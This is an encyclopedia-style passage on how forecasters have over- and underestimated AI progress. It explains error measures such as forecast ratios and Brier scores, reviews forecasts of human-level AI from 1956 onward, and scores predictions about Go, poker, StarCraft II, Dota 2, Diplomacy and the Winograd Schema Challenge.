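# Forecasters' underestimation of deep learning progress since 2016

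## What an error of pessimism is, and the older record of optimism

People have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Some forecasts give a date for a milestone, the first time a machine does a specified task, such as winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others give the score that AI systems will reach by a certain date on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Since about 2012, most of the progress has come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples. The year 2016 is a convenient starting point for checking forecasts against events, because that year a deep learning program beat one of the world's best Go players and several hundred researchers forecast dates for a long list of milestones.

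Two records of such forecasts point in opposite directions. The older one consists of predictions that machines would soon match people at nearly everything, and those whose dates have passed were wrong. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that people often infer from the field's history of hype that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Silva makes a similar argument in *We Have Been Here Before*, citing programs such as the General Problem Solver of the 1950s, which handled toy problems elegantly but failed on real ones.

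Newer forecasts seem more prone to underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI has surprised experts with its speed for more than a decade. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, participants underestimated AI progress, and those with the best general forecasting records underestimated it most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some recent forecasts have instead been too optimistic, most obviously those about driverless cars. The newer forecasts also mostly concern particular tasks, while the older ones concern human-level AI as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether recent progress has "genuinely broken the pattern or merely shifted it". How far the newer record offsets the older one depends on what counts as an error and who was forecasting.

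### Measuring a forecast error

An error of pessimism is one in which the event came sooner, or the score was higher, than the forecaster predicted. An error of optimism is one in which the event did not happen by the predicted date. Both words refer here only to the speed of progress, so someone who dreads advanced AI but expects it next year is an optimist. If the event has not happened and the predicted date is still ahead, the forecast is unresolved and its error is unknown.

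Under these definitions, a forecast for 2050 can turn out pessimistic on any day before then, but nobody can show that it was optimistic until 2050 is over. A count of errors taken a few years after long-range forecasts will therefore lean towards pessimism even if the forecasters had no bias.

For benchmarks, the simplest measure of error is the gap between the forecast and the actual score. If forecasters expect 50% on a mathematics benchmark and the best system scores 70%, they were 20 percentage points too low. But gaps of the same size can represent different amounts of improvement. A system that goes from 40% to 50% makes a sixth fewer mistakes, while one that goes from 85% to 95% makes two thirds fewer. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. The maximum also limits how large the gap can be, so a forecast of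 95% can be at most five points too low, however fast the field moves.

One can measure the error in a milestone forecast in years, but seven years is a small error on a forecast of fifty years and a large one on a forecast of ten. The ratio of actual to forecast wait accounts for this by dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster expected it to take. Suppose a researcher said in January 2020 that a machine would pass a certain law exam in ten years, and a machine passed it in January 2023. The gap is seven years and the ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. A ratio below 1 is an error of pessimism, and a ratio above 1 is an error of optimism. If the forecast date has passed and the event has not happened, the ratio has only a lower bound, which rises every year.

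Both measures treat a forecast as a single number, usually the median. This is the middle forecast of a group or, for one forecaster, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. But the researcher whose median was 2030 might have given AI a 25% chance of passing the exam by 2023, or only a 2% chance, which would be a much worse mistake. A third measure is therefore the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 25% chance often happen. Over many events, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance will happen.

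The Brier score condenses this into one figure. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Take a forecaster who made three forecasts about AI systems:

| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
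| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, and a third of that is 0.18. Lower is better, and this forecaster did somewhat better than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25. Nearly all of the forecaster's score comes from event B.

The score does not show whether a forecast was too low or too high, since a 30% forecast for something that happens and a 70% forecast for something that does not both score 0.49. Comparing averages does show this. The three probabilities average 0.47, but two of the three events happened (0.67), so this forecaster expected too little overall. Three events are far too few to establish a habit. Even thirty may provide less evidence than thirty independent events would, because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, and a single better language model can beat the forecasts on a dozen benchmarks in the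 same month.

### Who makes the forecasts

Machine learning researchers' recorded forecasts come mostly from surveys. Knowing the technology does not necessarily make them good at predicting dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on the psychology of expertise to argue that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive get no such feedback. The wording of a survey also affects its results. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects AI forecasts, points out that people tend to give earlier dates when they are given a probability and asked for the year than when they are given a year and asked for the probability.

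Superforecasters have the opposite strength. Organisers of forecasting competitions select them for accurate past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, and many have no special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

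Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users enter, is the best-known forecasting crowd that anyone can join. The site scores users on their forecasts, which gives them a reason to be careful. Prediction markets pay for correct forecasts, but AI Impacts notes that a market cannot reward a correct bet on an outcome that prevents the payout, such as human extinction, which many people believe could result from human-level AI.

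Then there are AI-focused individuals, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who follow the field for much of their working lives and often revise their views in public. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. That date moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020. Such people can do well on nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found their median forecasts close on most of the benchmarks it checked, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

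AI company leaders see systems that outsiders do not. They also have products to sell and investors to win, so their forecasts need separate treatment. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as expecting "powerful AI systems" by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Human-level AI, predicted from 1956 to 2000

The field began with an error of optimism. As Armstrong described it in a talk, the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 were more or less predicting human-level AI from a few months' work. Armstrong contrasted them with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit. Dreyfus's claim is not a clear case of an early error of pessimism, because Muehlhauser reviewed his 1965 report and judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible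 for a digital computer when his argument covered only computers programmed in the style of the day.

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the best-known overoptimistic forecasts. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their range would match that of the human mind in a "visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much these well-informed authors expected within about ten years. One of their predictions was precise enough to score. They said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty, four times as long, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Overly optimistic AI claims*, which collects such cases in order to temper current forecasts, says one reason for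 these misses is that turning a system that is right nine times in ten into one that almost never fails can take as long as all the work before it.

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually attribute this to Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Either way, the ratio is above 3 and still rising. Minsky (1967), in *Computation*, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. *Timeline of AI timelines* adds the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 gave a date of 2010.

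The optimism was real, but Muehlhauser, who traced many of these statements to their original sources, concluded that people commonly exaggerate it. Simon's famous sentence is much milder in context, because the surrounding passage explains that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work and some face-to-face services. The most extravagant quotation, in which Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

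Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial uses such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Some people were also cautious from the start. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off. But he warned in the same article that technological prophecies are "more often than not" far too conservative, because people assume linear growth when the real growth is exponential.

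The other argument for discounting is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. This claim was already folklore when Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 95 dated predictions and found that the most common distance was 15 to 25 years. The clustering is weaker than the claim suggests, since only 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same distances as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases, but 15 cases are weak evidence for that. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat that predictions cluster around 25 years, but they cite the same collection, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

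The paper also reported that experts predict no differently from laypeople, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had arrived at a prediction, which is too loosely related to expertise to support the finding. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who made them. The tendency to predict AGI in about twenty years turned out to be mainly found among people already committed to the idea. Of the predictions by researchers who pursue AGI directly, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of those by futurists, but only 27% of those by other AI researchers.

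AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, cuts the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and doubtful entries. Its six earliest predictions look unusually optimistic, since all of them are below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. The other predictions look similar before and after 2000.

The views of ordinary researchers in those years are harder to know, but one poll survives. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and warned that the answers were only "samples of subjective opinion". By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom list Michie's data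 points as percentages, but they add up to 62 and are almost certainly head counts, which give nearly the same shares.) How the respondents were chosen is unknown, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

Despite its faults, this poll contains many more predictions than the famous quotations do. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents to the poll and eleven other recorded predictions from before 1980. The respondents' median answer was fifty years, or 2022. If one holds that no machine has adult human intelligence as of the end of 2026, the ratio for that answer is about 1.08 so far, compared with more than 3 for Simon's twenty years. The largest group of respondents said more than fifty years, so they have made no error of optimism.

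The gap between Simon's prediction and the answers of Michie's respondents fits a pattern AI Impacts found in later data. People who volunteer a public prediction tend to name a date roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Those with exciting views are more likely to announce them and to be quoted afterwards. Predictions by today's company leaders can therefore fairly be compared with Simon's and Minsky's, but today's surveys are better compared with Michie's 1972 poll.

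## Predictions for Go, poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion thirty years too soon. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, people pointed to Go as a game that computers could not play well, and the best-known forecasts about Go put a computer victory too late. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, years before some specialists had expected.

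Forecasts about games can be hard to score, because "a machine will beat people" doesn't specify which people, how often or under what rules. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found this in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He had predicted that deep learning would bring progress in the video game StarCraft, and his test was whether one of the top three programs in an annual tournament would use it. The highest-placed program that did came fourth, so Brundage marked the forecast as false, though he admitted that good results on parts of the game could have let him call it true. Machine wins at poker, StarCraft and Dota raise similar doubts. The StarCraft forecast was either too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how it is read.

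### Forecasts about Go, 1997 to 2015

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Chess programs search through possible moves and replies, then evaluate the resulting positions, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. This method failed for Go, as the computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explain in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess, and the value of a stone depends on all the others on the board.

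The most extreme forecast that people still quote comes from The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), in which Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, guessed that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He had some reason to think so, since a reasonably intelligent beginner could then beat every existing program after a few months' practice. After AlphaGo's win, he told the same journalist, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had been "way off". The actual wait was under 19 years, so its ratio to the forecast wait is at most 0.19. Hut was an amateur, but some specialists were hardly more optimistic. Schaeffer, who had been writing game-playing programs since the 1980s, recalled in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected to see a computer beat the grand masters in his lifetime.

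Schaeffer had changed his mind because of Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers first applied to Go around 2005. A program using this method plays many games from the current position to the end with more or less random moves, and explores more deeply the moves that most often lead to a win. It therefore needs no formula for judging a position halfway through a game. By 2014 Crazy Stone, one of the best programs of this kind, had beaten a top professional after receiving a head start of four stones, and Schaeffer now thought it plausible that a program would soon beat the grand masters.

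Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was more cautious. When a Wired reporter asked him in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win without a head start, he said "I think maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. About a year and a half later, in October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, by five games to none. The ratio of actual to predicted time is therefore about 0.15. If the forecast required a win over one of the world's best players, the date is March 2016 and the ratio is just under 0.2. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, but his forecast was clearly too pessimistic by either measure.

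Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, also predicted about ten years, but he did so in 2007, so his ratio is about 0.9. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate. A straightforward reading of the trend therefore supported Coulom's answer.

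Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) described the victory over Lee as coming a decade earlier than many had predicted. In an essay written between AlphaGo's two matches, Brundage objected that nobody had polled experts properly and that the claim relied on a few hand-picked statements. He gave examples of experts who had expected faster progress. Michael Bowling, a computer scientist known for his work on poker, had told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was about a year too early. Brundage also reported that experts at a meeting on AI in games had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress. These examples are also hand-picked, but they show that the ten-year forecast was one of several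 views.

### Forecasts about the match with Lee Sedol

DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui quiet for three months, until Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo* on 27 January. On 22 December 2015, Metaculus users began forecasting whether a program would beat a ranked professional in 2016, unaware that one had already done so in 2015. The crowd's final forecast on Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) was 90%, but the news was public by then. Over the life of the question, the crowd scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, so its forecast must have been below 50% for part of that time.

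*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) treats the question as a sign that people expected the best human Go players to keep beating computers for a few more years. They probably did, but the question is weak evidence of it, because someone confident that a computer would win by 2019 could still have thought a win in 2016 specifically was unlikely.

The forecasts for the match itself are easier to judge. Lee Se-dol said in February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reported that he was less sure he could still win in a year's time. *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (The Korea Times, 2016) reported that he withdrew his forecast the day before the first game and said the program seemed able to imitate human intuition "a little bit".

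Most Go players had agreed with him. In a poll on a Go forum, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 71% of 113 voters picked Lee and 20% picked AlphaGo. The 20% may be too high, because some votes were probably added after the match. The stored copy of the poll shows 12 votes for AlphaGo by 4–1, but just after the match a member of the forum congratulated in the thread the seven people who had predicted that score. Bettors seem to have been less sure of Lee, since another member reported in the thread that a betting site was offering even odds.

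Those who backed Lee had mostly studied the games against Fan Hui, and they were right that the October version of AlphaGo would have struggled against Lee. A commenter on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65% to 75% on those grounds. Another participant in the discussion raised the question of how much AlphaGo would improve by March. That improvement proved decisive, and nobody outside DeepMind could measure it.

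The crowd then went from underestimating AlphaGo to overestimating it. After Lee lost the first two games, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one, and he won the fourth.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

People who expected a longer wait for a program like AlphaGo had misread the evidence if AlphaGo continued the existing trend in Go programs, but not if it broke from that trend. In that case, past progress was a poor guide even when read correctly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, meaning that each year the best program needed a head start about one stone smaller against the same opponent. Faster hardware accounted for around half of the improvement.

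Grace also measured the effect of hardware alone in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 points, and less at higher levels of play. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time.

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who argues that AlphaGo added only a small amount of innovation to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". He thinks its technical ancestors are easy to find, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

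Brundage argued in his 2016 essay that much of the jump came from increased spending on hardware. He found no earlier Go program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks faster than CPUs do. DeepMind's published ratings put the smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, only slightly above the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen.

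DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points, the smallest AlphaGo at about 2,200 and the largest at a little over 3,100. About 300 of the 1,200 points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo separate programs on broadly similar machines, and about 900 came with extra hardware. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, which would have gained the older programs up to 800 points at Grace's rate of 100 per doubling. AlphaGo therefore gained a fairly ordinary amount from each doubling, but it used an unusually large amount of hardware. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) similarly concludes from Brundage's graph that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth in rating, or less, so further gains would need better algorithms as well.

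This division probably gives the new method too little credit. AlphaGo's neural networks proposed moves and evaluated positions, and a version with one GPU could barely use them. With eight GPUs, still in a single machine, it was far ahead of Crazy Stone. Brundage himself thought one of the most interesting findings was that AlphaGo outperformed every existing program even without tree search. Hardware also doesn't explain all of AlphaGo's progress between October and March, when DeepMind was improving the program in every way it could.

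There is also a dispute about which earlier programs to compare AlphaGo with. In the months before the announcement, two other teams had added neural networks to their programs. Facebook's program rose by two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached an even higher rank. AlphaGo's lead over these programs was smaller, but it was still ahead. They had also improved much faster than one stone a year, so progress was already departing from the old trend before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

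The strength of the best Go program did jump, by about five years' worth of progress at the old rate if one amateur rank is about 230 points, as DeepMind estimated. Most of the jump disappears after adjusting for hardware, but forecasters such as Coulom were still wrong because they had predicted the best program's absolute strength. They mainly failed to foresee that a rich company would put 15 to 20 researchers and a large cluster of machines on a problem that individuals and small university groups had worked on until then. Brundage did take this into account. He extended the hardware curve to the longer thinking time of the coming match, found that AlphaGo might reach Lee's level with no other improvement, and gave it a very good chance of winning.

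Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, suggests 2017 as the date for superhuman play, as opposed to one famous victory. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and in October DeepMind reported a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke had faced. By this standard, Hsu's 2007 forecast of ten years was exactly right.

### Go learned from as few games as a person plays

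*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones in May and June 2016, soon after the match. Because a machine had just beaten Lee, the survey set a harder milestone for Go, which required a program to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

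The median answer was 17.6 years, or early 2034. But Levermore (2023), who checked the survey's forecasts against events, reports a median of 8.5 years for the same milestone, or about the end of 2024. The difference comes mostly from the wording effect that AI Impacts had described. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both forms of the question, while Levermore used only respondents who had to name a year, whose answers tend to be earlier.

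DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned without any human games and became far stronger than the program that beat Lee. But it played almost five million games against itself in its first three days, about a hundred times Lee's lifetime total. Levermore counted the milestone as unmet in early 2023, and it still is. The forecast was too optimistic if judged by the shorter median, with a ratio of about 1.2 so far, and is unresolved if judged by the longer one.

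Even this is uncertain, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose. Once programs were far better than any person, labs had little reason to train one on only 50,000 games, so the lack of such a program does not prove that nobody could have built it.

### Poker

In poker, unlike Go, some information is hidden from each player, and a good player has to bluff. Early programs did best at heads-up poker, which has only two players. In 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. In January 2017 Claudico's successor, Libratus, played four specialists in this game at a casino in Pittsburgh. Betting sites initially put the odds against Libratus at about 4 to 1, implying a roughly 20% chance of winning. Over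 120,000 hands it won about $1.8 million in chips, a margin far too large to explain by luck.

The bettors were slightly too pessimistic, but 20% is not a very low probability, and humans had won the last public test. As with AlphaGo, the people setting the odds had seen an old version of the program and had no way to judge the new one.

The 2016 survey asked when a program could "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The main event is a tournament with thousands of entrants at full tables, so a program that can face only one opponent would not qualify. The median forecast was 3.6 years in Grace and colleagues and 3 years in Levermore, or between mid-2019 and early 2020. In July 2019 the makers of Libratus, working with Facebook, presented Pluribus, which played no-limit hold'em at tables of six. It won overall across 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals,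 each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker.

If Pluribus meets the milestone, the ratio is about 0.9 on one median and about 1 on the other, so the forecast would be nearly exact. Levermore accepts that researchers reached the milestone in time. But Pluribus played under easier conditions than those of a tournament, because every player began every hand with the same number of chips. In a tournament, stack sizes change, players drop out, and the best strategy changes with them. Researchers surveyed in 2022 still expected the milestone to be some way off. On the other hand, "well enough to win" is not a very high bar in a game with so much luck, and an amateur won the main event in 2003.

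### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which both players move at once and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In January 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind did not announce the results until January 2019, so the public did not yet know at the end of 2018 that the event had happened.

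The conditions of those wins favoured AlphaStar. It played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and Wünsch normally played a different race. The program had access to everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In some fights it also gave orders faster and more precisely than a person can. When Komincz played a new version that had to use the camera, he won.

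By October 2019 DeepMind had removed most of these advantages. The new AlphaStar used the camera, had a limited action rate and played all three races anonymously on the game's public server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Only 24 researchers in the 2016 survey estimated when a program would beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, and no milestone had fewer answers. Their median was 6 years according to Grace and colleagues and 5 according to Levermore, or between mid-2021 and mid-2022. If Grandmaster rank is good enough, AlphaStar met the milestone in 3.3 years, so the researchers were too pessimistic and the ratio of actual to predicted time is between 0.55 and 0.7. But a Grandmaster is one of the top few hundred players in a region, and AlphaStar's ratings were hundreds of points below those of the very best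 professionals, who would have been clear favourites against it. Taken literally, the milestone was not met in 2019, and Levermore judged it still unmet in 2023. If that is right, and no later program has met it, more than ten years have passed and the ratio is above 1.7 and rising.

The survey's StarCraft question is better read literally, because it specified the best players and not merely strong ones. But the survey asked what a lab could do if it tried, and DeepMind moved on to other problems after 2019, so this reading doesn't show that researchers overestimated the technology. StarCraft therefore should not count as a clear error in either direction, although people often list AlphaStar among the milestones that came early.

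### Dota 2 and Diplomacy

The 2016 survey had no questions about Dota 2 or Diplomacy. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. The clearest dated statement came from OpenAI, which developed a Dota 2 program called OpenAI Five. In June 2018 it said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's world championship, with a restricted set of heroes, but warned that it might not succeed. OpenAI Five lost both its games there, one to a Brazilian professional team and one to a group of veteran Chinese players.

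In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI had aimed to do this in about two months and took nearly ten, almost five times as long. A target is not quite a forecast, and eight months is a short delay, but OpenAI was too optimistic. The match also used restricted rules. Teams could choose from only 17 heroes, while the full game had more than a hundred, and the rules left out some items and abilities that let a player control several units at once. Choosing and combining heroes is a large part of professional strategy. OpenAI ended its public matches without attempting the full game.

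Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. No player can keep winning without allies, and promises are not binding. A program therefore has to hold conversations, guess whom to trust and plan moves that fit its agreements. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league, and its average score was more than double theirs. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

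That makes Cicero a strong player, but not a superhuman one. It played league members of varied ability in a fast format, with five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Meta did not test it in a series against the world's best players. The result surprised many people because Diplomacy depends so much on persuasion. But their surprise is poor evidence that forecasters were wrong, because no dated forecast is available for comparison.

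### Which forecasts were too pessimistic

Nearly all the clear cases in which forecasters were too pessimistic about these games involve Go. Levermore found the 2016 survey fairly accurate overall, but judged that AI had progressed more slowly in game playing than the researchers expected. Brundage marked seven of his forecasts for 2017 as true and four as false. All four false forecasts overestimated progress, and two of them were about games. He noted that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could not have been too low.

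One reason for the difference is that the Go forecasts came before the deep learning results, while most of the others came after them. By mid-2016 researchers had seen AlphaGo win, and they took this into account in their dates for poker and StarCraft. The later forecasts also had stricter conditions, and companies tended to stop after a striking result, often before fully meeting them.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Ratio | Assessment |
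|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: Hut, 1997 | 100 years or more | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | At most 0.19 | Error of pessimism |
| Go: Hsu, 2007 | About 10 years | Same | About 0.9 | Nearly right |
| Go: Yamashita, 2011 | 4 years | Same | About 1.25 | Slight error of optimism |
| Go: Coulom, 2014 | About 10 years | AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | About 0.15 | Error of pessimism |
| Go: Bowling, 2015 | At most 5 years | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | No single date given | Correct |
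| Go: Lee Sedol, February 2016 | Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 | Lee lost 4–1 | Not applicable | Error of pessimism |
| Go from as few games as a person plays: 2016 survey | 8.5 or 17.6 years | Not met | Above 1.2, or unresolved | Unmet |
| Heads-up poker: betting sites, January 2017 | About 20% for Libratus | Libratus won | Not applicable | Modest error of pessimism |
| World Series of Poker: 2016 survey | 3 or 3.6 years | Pluribus, July 2019 | 0.9 to 1 | On time, if equal stacks are acceptable |
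| StarCraft II, any professional: Brundage, 2017 | 50% by the end of 2018 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | About 1 | On time, on eased terms |
| StarCraft II, the best players: 2016 survey | 5 or 6 years | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, October 2019 | 0.55 to 0.7 if that counts, otherwise above 1.7 | Disputed; unmet as worded |
| Dota 2: OpenAI's target, June 2018 | August 2018 | OpenAI Five beat OG, April 2019 | About 5 | Error of optimism, on eased terms |
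| Diplomacy | No dated forecast | Cicero in the top tenth, 2022 | Not applicable | Cannot be scored |

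## Tests built to be hard for machines: Winograd schemas to ARC-AGI

Since 2011, researchers have deliberately built several benchmarks from questions that people find easy and machines could not yet answer. AI systems have since matched or nearly matched people on all of them, in one case in less than six months. These results are weaker evidence of a forecasting error than Coulom's ten-year estimate for Go, because someone who calls a test hard is not predicting when machines will pass it. People did make dated forecasts for a few of these tests, and some were too early and others too late.

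### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun whose meaning depends on that difference. The standard example is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the machine has to say what the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right half the time, because that rule gives the right answer for one sentence of each pair and the wrong answer for the other. People get about 95% right.

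In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed these questions in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots had fooled judges with jokes and evasions, which don't help with a question that has two possible answers. The three researchers also thought word statistics would not help much, because the two alternative words tend to occur in similar contexts, yet swapping them changes the answer. They argued that getting the trophy question right requires knowing that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small. They ruled out pairs that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast".

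In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described the Winograd Schema Challenge as "far beyond the current state of the art", which was true then and for several years afterwards. They did not say when it would be solved, but they expected the solution to come from writing commonsense knowledge down in a formal language and giving programs procedures to reason with it. They left other researchers free to try statistics.

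The only competition took place in 2016, at a conference in New York. Six systems attempted 60 unpaired preliminary questions, taken mostly from books. The best system got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples and did no better than chance. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round.

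Progress was then very fast. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original collection, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5%, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams took language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on pronoun questions. This progress involved hardly any of the formal reasoning that Levesque and colleagues had favoured.

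Two of the challenge's creators, Davis and Morgenstern, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), where they admit that the success of machine learning went against their "expectations and predictions". They also report that some colleagues had expected something like it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques that solved the problem without any understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. Neither man predicted when this would happen, and the paper's authors picked out the warnings after the event, so they show only that opinion was divided.

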